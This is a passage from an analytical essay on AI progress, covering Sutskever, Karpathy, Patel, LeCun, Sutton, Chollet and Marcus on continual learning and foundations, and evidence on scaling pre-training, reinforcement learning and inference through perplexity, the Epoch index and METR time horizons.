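This speculation rests on one patient, whose case Sutskever recalled from memory. The patient's injury may have damaged his decision-making directly. Sutskever was tentative about the idea and acknowledged that pre-training might provide something equivalent.

### Five to twenty years

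Sutskever hopes to build a very good learner, which he likened to a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but can pick up any job. It would gain much of its competence after release, through continual learning. He said a system that learns as well as a human might arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. He expected the current approach to "go some distance and then peter out".

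Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever clarified his comments on X. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements without stalling, but "something important" to remain missing. The Decoder described this as walking back his comments, but he had already told Patel that current systems would continue to improve without being "it". The clarification therefore mostly withdraws the suggestion that progress would peter out.

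### Karpathy's decade of problems

Karpathy agrees with much of the diagnosis but expects a smaller change from current methods. When others were calling 2025 the year of agents, he said agents would need a decade before they could do the work of an employee or an intern. He described this estimate as intuition, based on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

His view of RL is harsher than Sutskever's. He called it "terrible", and better only than the earlier method of imitating people. In RL, a model makes hundreds of attempts and learns from a single number at the end of each, which he compared to sucking supervision through a straw. By contrast, a person who solves a problem reviews the work and judges which parts were good.

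Models also lack a way to turn what they take in during a conversation into lasting knowledge. Karpathy called what a model learned in training a "hazy recollection" and compared the text in front of it to working memory. By Patel's rough estimate, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage for each training token, but keeps about 320 kilobytes for each token in the current conversation, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than understanding, but they help explain why a model can follow a chapter closely when the text is in its prompt and be vague about the same book otherwise. The working memory is lost when the conversation ends. People seem to turn some of theirs into lasting knowledge during sleep, but Karpathy saw no equivalent in language models.

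It is hard to improve a model by having it reflect on its day and train on the reflections. If you ask a model ten times to think about a chapter, he said, the ten answers will be nearly the same. Each looks fine by itself, but training on too many of them makes the model worse. He also thinks that memorising so well holds models back. They can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice, whereas people can't and so have to look for patterns. He would like to remove most of the stored facts and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters.

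Karpathy thought the field needed three to five more major updates to its algorithms. He still expected the AI of 2035 to be a giant neural network trained by small adjustments to its parameters, and on the whole he did not expect a paradigm shift. His view falls between those of people who think steady improvements are enough and people who are waiting for a breakthrough.

### Patel and the saxophone

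Patel came to a similar view as a user. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show. He rated them five out of ten at tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and they stayed there because, unlike his human editors, they didn't improve with practice. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played either, so that nobody learns the instrument however good the notes become.

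Patel therefore thought that if progress stopped, AI would take over less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person can. He expected rapid progress after that, since copies of one model could learn every job at once and pool what they learned.

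In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued against people who expect human-level AI soon. If a human-like learner were close, he reasoned, laboratories would have little reason to pay for such training environments. The same point was behind his later question to Amodei about Excel. Patel had also become more cautious about what would happen after such a learner arrived. In a passage that a reader quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicts diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants each learning a great deal and the millionth perhaps learning almost nothing new.

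In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), he still argues, again using the saxophone example, that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if they pass only written notes from one session to the next. Much research has nevertheless gone towards better notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing what is in the model's context.

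Others are more hopeful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts Patel's and Sutskever's pessimism with Amodei's statement in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence on continual learning. Like Karpathy, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a missing path between working memory and parameters, but it suggests that recent methods for updating the parameters may be closer to working than people assume.

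### Models have improved since

The main objection to all three men's arguments is that models have become much better since they spoke, especially at writing code. This weakens Karpathy's argument most. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a chatbot, and had found agents of little use. They kept trying to replace his method of coordinating eight GPUs with the standard one. He concluded that models were poor at code nobody had written before, and gave this as a reason for his longer timelines. Engineers at an AI company presumably write a good deal of unusual code, so if some at Anthropic now leave it to models, as Amodei says, that reason is weaker than in October 2025. Sutskever's story about the two bugs also describes late-2025 models.

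Better models do little to refute Patel's claim about learning on the job, because a model can start out more skilled and still not improve as it works. They don't refute Sutskever's claim about generalisation either, since the hard-working student in his analogy also gets better with another 10,000 hours of practice. Refuting that claim would take evidence about how much models learn from a given amount of experience. His clarification makes it even harder to test, because he now expects steady gains and hasn't said what the important missing thing is.

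A more serious challenge is that the gap exists but doesn't have to be closed first. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Patel's June essay that models' weaknesses in learning are matters of degree. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Developers can compensate with huge numbers of practice tasks. They can afford this because a model has to learn something only once for every copy to be able to use it. Greenblatt expects AI systems to fully automate AI research before they learn as efficiently as the best people.

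Greenblatt also estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, half the computation used to train Chinchilla, and expected training runs to reach 10^27 FLOP. If a model could learn as efficiently as a person with the same amount of computation, existing computers could make it vastly superhuman almost at once. So either that efficiency is still some way off, or it takes more computation per example than the brain appears to use, which is the complication Sutskever raised about neurons.

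One of the writers of *AI 2027*, replying to the same essay, thought that automated research would probably produce AIs that can learn on the job. He argued that once AIs can do the coding, advances that seem to be due in 2032 could arrive within the year. On that view, Sutskever may be right that an idea is missing but wrong that people will have to find it.

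## The case that language models are the wrong foundation

Sutskever and Karpathy would keep most of a language model and change how it learns. Four other critics think a system built mainly by predicting text is a bad place to start, but they disagree about what it lacks. Yann LeCun thinks it lacks a model of the physical world, and Richard Sutton thinks it lacks a goal and experience of its own. François Chollet thinks it learns new skills too inefficiently, and Gary Marcus thinks it needs explicit rules and symbols.

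### LeCun's compounding errors

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is best known in this debate for an argument about how language models write. They are autoregressive, which means that the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and picks the next one given everything so far. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

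P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes this formula from his slides. If e is 1%, the chance of success is 37% over 100 tokens and 0.004% over 1,000. LeCun adds, in a thread copied into the Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can reduce e but can't remove the problem. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning would have even odds of success if e were about 1 in 14,000.

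Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems meet its assumptions. The formula treats every error as unrecoverable. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, Gwern Branwen objected that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error can therefore fall as the text gets longer.

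A small change to the arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let the model go wrong with probability ε at each step when it is on track, and get back on track with probability c when it isn't. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a paper about the limits of transformers, proves that if the chance of recovery is at most c, the long-run chance of being wrong is at least 1 − c/(c + ε). With ε at 1% and recovery at exactly c, the chance of being on track is:

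| Chance of recovery per step (c) | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

Errors aren't equally likely at every token, either. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. They argue that the rest are so predictable from grammar and nearby words that their error rate approaches zero. The chance of writing 1,000 tokens without an error is 0.004% if every token carries a 1% risk, but 40% if only 90 do and the rest carry none. Even so, if the share of risky tokens stays fixed, the chance of success still declines exponentially with length, though 11 times more slowly. Avoiding exponential decline requires the number of risky tokens to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this,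 but have not measured it on any single benchmark.

Dependence between errors can also make things worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier mistakes stay in the context and raise the risk of later ones. If that effect had a strength of 2%, a failure rate of 1% at the first step would reach 7% by the hundredth, though the paper doesn't fit its model to data. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calls LeCun's formula optimistic for a similar reason. That isn't quite right, because a mistake that makes a second one more likely doesn't change the odds of a run with no mistakes, though it does make recovery harder.

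So the formula doesn't limit how reliable language models can be over long outputs. That depends on how often they notice and repair mistakes, which developers can train for. Reasoning models such as o1 do better when they write more before answering, which could not happen if the error rate per token, e, were fixed and no error could be repaired. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that the independence of errors is a strong assumption, as *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes.

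### Predicting what matters in a video

LeCun's second argument is that text says too little about the physical world. Video says much more, but a model that tries to predict every pixel wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which works in three steps:

1. **Encode.** Developers hide parts of a video. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into a representation, a long list of numbers.
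2. **Predict.** A second network, the predictor, uses that list to estimate the representation of the hidden parts. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the representation that a copy of the encoder produces from the full video. It never compares pixels, so the encoder can leave out what is unpredictable.
3. **Plan.** Developers then train a predictor that also takes a robot's actions as input. The system encodes the current camera image and an image of the goal, estimates where various sequences of actions would lead, and picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process.

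The second step fails if the encoder gives every video the same list of numbers, because prediction is then perfect but useless. V-JEPA, the video version, avoids this by using a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly and that training doesn't adjust directly.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video. It then scored 77.3% on a test of recognising actions by their motion, according to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field. With fewer than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, the planning version learned to control robot arms in unfamiliar surroundings, without any training or reward for the particular task. This is a strong result for so little robot data, but the tasks involved grasping and moving objects, and *V-JEPA 2* (2025) says the system planned with subgoals it was given. More recently, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported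 that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the training target but showed that current models "stay brittle".

V-JEPA 2 is also weaker evidence against language models than it may seem. Its developers got their results partly by scaling up training on video, and they connected the same encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. A world model could therefore add to a language model instead of replacing it.

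LeCun's prediction about text and physics failed quickly. In January 2022 he told Fridman that no text explains the obvious fact that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Aschenbrenner lists this among the sceptics' failed forecasts, since GPT-4 could reason about such situations a year later. Text evidently contains more physics than LeCun thought, though answering a question about a table is much easier than controlling a robot that pushes one.

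By 2026 LeCun was conceding more. The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he told Wired that language models are "becoming really good at generating code" but won't lead to human-level intelligence. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October that they excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while the physical world is much less predictable. He pointed out that nobody has built a fully self-driving car, although any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. Sutskever uses the same example but partly credits evolution for the teenager's ability to learn so quickly.

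The concession about mathematics matters because one bad step ruins a long proof. If language models do well at proofs, little is left of the compounding-error argument, and LeCun's case depends on the narrower claim that they deal poorly with the physical world. A system could surpass people at mathematics, software and much of science, be very bad at physical tasks such as cooking, and still meet most of the definition of superintelligence.

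### Sutton and learning from consequences

Sutton thinks an intelligent system has to act, see what happens, and learn from it, so his objection to language models applies almost as much to a model that watches videos as to one that reads. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he argued that without a goal, nothing makes one action better than another. Reinforcement learning supplies a goal through its reward, but a language model learns only what a person said in some situation, so it can't find out whether saying it was a good idea. Sutton thinks such a model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

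Patel replied that next-token prediction is a prediction, and that training corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response. If a user replies unexpectedly, the model's parameters don't change. Patel pointed out that models change course within a chain of reasoning, but Sutton wanted an adjustment that lasts.

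Sutton is right about released models, whose parameters normally stay fixed, but his account of training is too simple. The internet contains both sides of conversations and the results of experiments, so a model trained to predict its text also has to predict how people replied and how experiments turned out. But it can't try something else and see whether the result changes.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives models some of what Sutton asks for. Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why that approach couldn't extend to other fields. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case because its consequences follow from known rules, while the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned.

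### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe what they want instead. David Silver led the team behind AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go. They argue that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system has been used up or soon will be, and that theorems and technologies nobody has discovered aren't in it. Future agents would therefore learn mainly from data they generate themselves. They would differ from the chatbots of early 2025 in four ways:

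- They would learn over months or years, where a chatbot mostly starts afresh with each conversation.
- They would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as by talking to people.
- Their rewards would come from consequences. A person who has eaten a cake gives this kind of feedback, while an expert who judges the recipe in advance does not.
- They would plan by predicting what their actions would do to the world, and would not have to reason in human language.

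The third change matters most for superintelligence, because an agent can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate if they approve or reject every action in advance. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could set a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network could turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would then adjust that reward over time based on the user's satisfaction.

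Their main example is AlphaProof, which achieved a medal-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs. This combination fits Patel's argument, made in reply to Sutton, that imitation and learning from experience are continuous and complementary. AlphaZero fits Sutton's view better because it learned Go without any human games and beat AlphaGo, which had used them. However, AlphaZero knew the rules exactly and could play as many games as it needed.

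Sutton's position can look odd because his essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a favourite of people who scale language models. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects this knowledge to become a hindrance, as it did in his essay's historical cases, when text runs out and systems that learn from experience keep improving. He accepts that one could start from human knowledge and then add experience, but says that in practice researchers become attached to the knowledge. He admits that his explanation for this is speculation. His forecast is plausible because it fits what happened in chess and speech recognition, but no general agent trained from experience alone has yet overtaken language models.

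Sutton is also critical of synthetic data. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "a big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. His co-founder Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good, and asks who would produce it if all the laboratories' engineers went on holiday.

Sutton's own design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An agent notices something about its situation, such as a toy making a sound, and sets itself the problem of making it happen again. It learns a way of behaving that achieves this, which Sutton calls an option. It also learns what the option leads to, so it can later plan in large steps instead of single movements. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said he couldn't show large-scale examples because OaK needs reliable continual learning, which doesn't exist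 yet (The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026)).

Sutton and LeCun want different kinds of world model. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports that in July Sutton criticised the idea that a world model should be a low-level physics simulator. He wants one that can answer questions such as whether he would be happy in a certain job.

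In April 2025, Silver and Sutton called the transition to the era of experience "imminent". That prediction has come partly true. Reinforcement learning has grown, and in July 2026 Sutton told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that agents were reopening this path after the field had relied too much on human data for eight years. But he still complained that language models' weights never change, so the lifelong learning at the centre of the prediction has not arrived.

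Sutton also seems to have become less satisfied with existing methods. The 2025 paper says that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation. In 2026, The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". But when the Sequoia interviewers asked Javed whether his algorithms could help language models learn continually, he said yes, provided that developers trained a new model with them from the start. That would be a new way of training a network, which is closer to what Sutskever wants than to a different foundation. Sutton's timeline isn't far from Sutskever's either. After winning the Turing Award, he put the chance of human-like intelligence at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 (BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton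 calls doomers "out of line"*).

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, thinks the field has been measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill from intelligence. A system can be excellent at a task because its developers built in the answer or gave it unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. Leaving out some weights, the score for one task is roughly

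generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and all the quantities are amounts of information. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar problems, both starting with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 more units of experience and the other needs 990, their totals are 20 and 1,000, so the first is 50 times as intelligent on that task. Practising on close variations of the test lowers the score in two ways, because it adds experience and makes the test more familiar. By this measure, Sutskever's hard-working student is skilled but not very intelligent.

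One objection to the definition is that an employer may not care how much training a system needed if it does the job. Greenblatt also pointed out that every copy of a model benefits from the same training. The definition still matters when nobody can practise for a task in advance, as with an open scientific problem.

Chollet's remedy is program search, in which a system facing a new problem would look for a short program that reproduces the examples it has seen, then run that program on new cases. A program that mirrors a grid works on any grid, whereas a network may have learned to mirror only grids like those in its training data. The difficulty is that there are so many possible programs. With 100 basic operations, there are 10 billion programs five steps long. If a neural network could narrow each step to five promising operations, only 3,125 would remain. Chollet therefore wants to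 keep deep learning, but use it to guide the search.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI, the set of puzzles Chollet had designed to test his definition. He called it a breakthrough and suggested that o3 was searching through chains of thought as if they were programs in ordinary language, though OpenAI had not published how it worked. He also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the puzzles. It did, though later models scored above 30%. If he was right about how o3 worked, training a language model with reinforcement learning had produced a form of program search. That would support his view of what language models had been missing, but weaken the case for starting from something other than a language model.

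### Marcus and symbols

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need operations on variables, like those in algebra. In an early experiment he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers from its input to its output, but showed it only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it still put 0 at the end. Each output digit had its own connections, and those for the last digit had never had to produce a 1. People who see the same examples usually infer the rule "copy the input", which works for any number.

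Large transformers share connections across positions and train on vastly more data, so the experiment's result doesn't apply to them directly. But Marcus thinks they have the same weakness in a milder form, and that they make things up because they have no explicit record of facts to check against. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed a hybrid in which neural networks would learn from raw data, while symbolic machinery would store knowledge, apply rules and keep an explicit model of the situation, such as who is where and what each person knows.

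Marcus now says that the industry has partly adopted neurosymbolic AI without admitting it. In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he pointed out that leading models do better when they can write and run code. A Python interpreter is symbolic because it applies exact rules to variables. AlphaProof's proof checker is symbolic too, so Marcus can cite AlphaProof in support of his view, while Silver and Sutton use it to illustrate learning from experience.

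This is a fair point against anyone who says that a network alone is enough, but it is weaker support for Marcus's proposal as a whole. The language model decides when to use the interpreter and writes the program, and it learned to do both through the kind of training he distrusts. The interpreter is ordinary software that existed long before models used it. Calling a calculator when needed also falls short of the lasting, explicit model of the world that he asked for in 2020. Tool use looks more like an ordinary improvement to language models than a new foundation.

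Marcus's forecasts about particular failures have held up poorly. In early 2020 he published everyday questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as what you start when you drop matches on kindling and logs in a fireplace, and used them to argue that such models don't understand the world. As Aschenbrenner notes, GPT-3 solved many of the problems Marcus found in GPT-2, and GPT-4 solved many of those he then found in GPT-3. Marcus can reply that each new model still fails in some way that a person would not, but that claim is much harder to test than his original examples.

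He has since accepted a better test. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI could do most of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing long programs without bugs, making a Nobel-level discovery, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

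## Whether more compute still buys progress

Marcus and Brundage won't know who won until the end of 2027, but there is already evidence on whether more compute still makes models better. Developers can use compute for pre-training, RL or inference, and the gains from each seem to differ.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

AI companies usually keep the loss of their models secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A base model is the network after pre-training and before RL. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. The post reports log-perplexity, which is another name for cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is that loss converted into a number of equally likely options.

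| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity (assuming natural logarithms) | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but he expects something transformative |

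Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The first line falls by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but GPT-4 alone was 0.08 below GPT-3.5, so most of the early improvement came in one step and little followed. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same although they were nearly three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model that did about as well as the later GPT-5.5.

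Sutskever predicted the end of pre-training in the middle of that flat stretch, and OpenAI's base models fit his prediction for another year. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) takes the series as proof that pre-training still works. He is right about 2026, but o1 and its successors came out during the flat years. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, so models can improve a lot while this measure stays flat.

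It is also hard to say how much effective compute the recent fall represents, because Pachocki doesn't know the floor (E in the scaling law) for this code. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in effective compute. If that holds here, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 5 times the effective compute with a floor of 0.30, and about 120 times with a floor of 0.65.

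A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may also have distorted the curve. If each new token covers 10% more text, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a 10% higher loss per token, 1.00 instead of 0.91. OpenAI changed its tokens with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the flat years hide some real progress. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, has also suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it but notes that the sample of code is small. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other companies' figures aren't available, so nobody can check whether they show the same pattern.

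### Why the loss stood still

One account of the flat years comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had made a sensible choice, because with reasoning models, RL on a smaller model gave more improvement per dollar than a bigger pre-training run. Doing the same amount of RL on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have cost more and taken longer, while competitors were releasing models every few months. Epoch expected the fall in training compute to be temporary.

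The other, less flattering account comes from a LessWrong user, gw (2026). *gw's Shortform* calls it common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed for two years to scale up pre-training. It suggests that the company then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused compute for a few larger runs in quick succession. Brockman's remark about "two years' worth of research" fits this account, since he was describing a model from around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

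OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI systems helping with the work. This account is close to gw's, but without the failure. It also makes 2026 a poor test of whether scaling or new ideas matter more, because OpenAI added both at about the same time.

### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it in a single training run between 2026 and 2032.

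At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, over a thousand times the estimated compute used for GPT-4. Developers can also reuse text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes through a dataset were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that further passes helped less and less. Four passes through 300 trillion tokens would supply enough data for a training run of about 4 × 10^29 FLOP.

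So Sutskever was right that there is only one internet, but that limit doesn't have to stop pre-training this decade. However, the calculation treats all 300 trillion tokens as equally useful. Much public text is advertising or near-duplicates, and developers have presumably used the best of it already.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Patel had told Amodei that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL, but there was at least one candidate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted this curve:

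R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems a model solves after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved beforehand. A is the share it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how abruptly the gain occurs. The team fitted the curve to the early part of a run and predicted the rest, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, with good accuracy.

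For example, take a model that solves 20% of the problems before RL, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Problems solved | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 16 points |
| 10,000 | 56% | 16 points |
| 100,000 | 60% | 3 points |

Someone who had seen only the first three rows would report, as Amodei did, the same gain each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. The two accounts are therefore compatible. The open question is how close the leading laboratories are to the top of their curves, and they haven't published enough for outsiders to tell.

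The curve also shows whether a change in method raises a model's ceiling or only helps the model approach it faster. Most of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested, such as how to average the training signal, mainly affected speed. A few raised the ceiling. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a higher ceiling too. A laboratory that had kept adding compute without the precision fix would have concluded that RL couldn't get past 52%. However, any score that can't exceed 100% has to level off eventually, and this ceiling applies to one model on one kind of mathematics problem. Amodei plans to keep adding new kinds of task, each with its own curve.

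### The price of longer reasoning

Ord was more pessimistic about RL. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1 and observed that the model's score on a mathematics contest rose only half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. A gain that took 100 times as much inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

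Companies could afford such multiples at first because they were spending so little on RL. If RL takes up 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. Once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Ord thinks that much of the rapid progress since o1 came from this one-off opportunity. He adds that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to reason for longer, which makes every answer more expensive.

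Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees about how much of the recent progress the extra inference explains. A reader's comment there suggests checking whether the cost of running the models on a set of tasks grows faster than the length of the tasks. If both double every four months, an hour's worth of work costs the same as before. Ord's worry applies if cost doubles faster.

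OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of inference a day at list prices in October 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration*, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth over a year of 250 working days. List prices overstate what inference costs OpenAI, but when the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Rising inference costs can evidently be worth paying for AI research, though most office work is worth much less per hour.

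### Two measures of overall ability

Perplexity doesn't capture gains from RL and inference, so measuring overall progress requires tests of finished systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using the values that best reproduce the scores. This lets Epoch compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they share few benchmarks. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. The gain since GPT-5 is about 16 points a year, roughly the same as the average pace since 2024.

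As with IQ, the distance between two scores depends on how statisticians built the scale, so nobody can say that the rise from 150 to 167 is a bigger step than the earlier rise from 130 to 147. The index also covers only what benchmarks test, and developers train their models to do well on those tests.

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times people on software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus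 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the larger task set METR introduced in January 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The latest figures are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. METR (2026) found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced its estimate for that model by 40%. Errors in the human completion times may also inflate the best models' horizons. Using one method, METR estimated that the true values are about 30% lower, but it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

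In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that succeeding half the time is a low standard and asks for data at 95% or 99%. The curve gives a rough idea of the horizons at those success rates. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, so its odds of success rose from 1:1 to 4:1 when tasks were a quarter as long. If that pattern continued, it would reach 95% on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes. Both are much shorter than 16 hours, though a 99% horizon of 10 minutes would still be longer than GPT-4's 50% horizon.

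### Real work is messier

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that software scores the tasks, that none involve working with anyone else, and that few penalise mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and too biased to support its conclusions.

METR tried to meet some of these objections by using longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. These results bear on Amodei's remaining doubt about whether skills learned on checkable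 tasks carry over to others.

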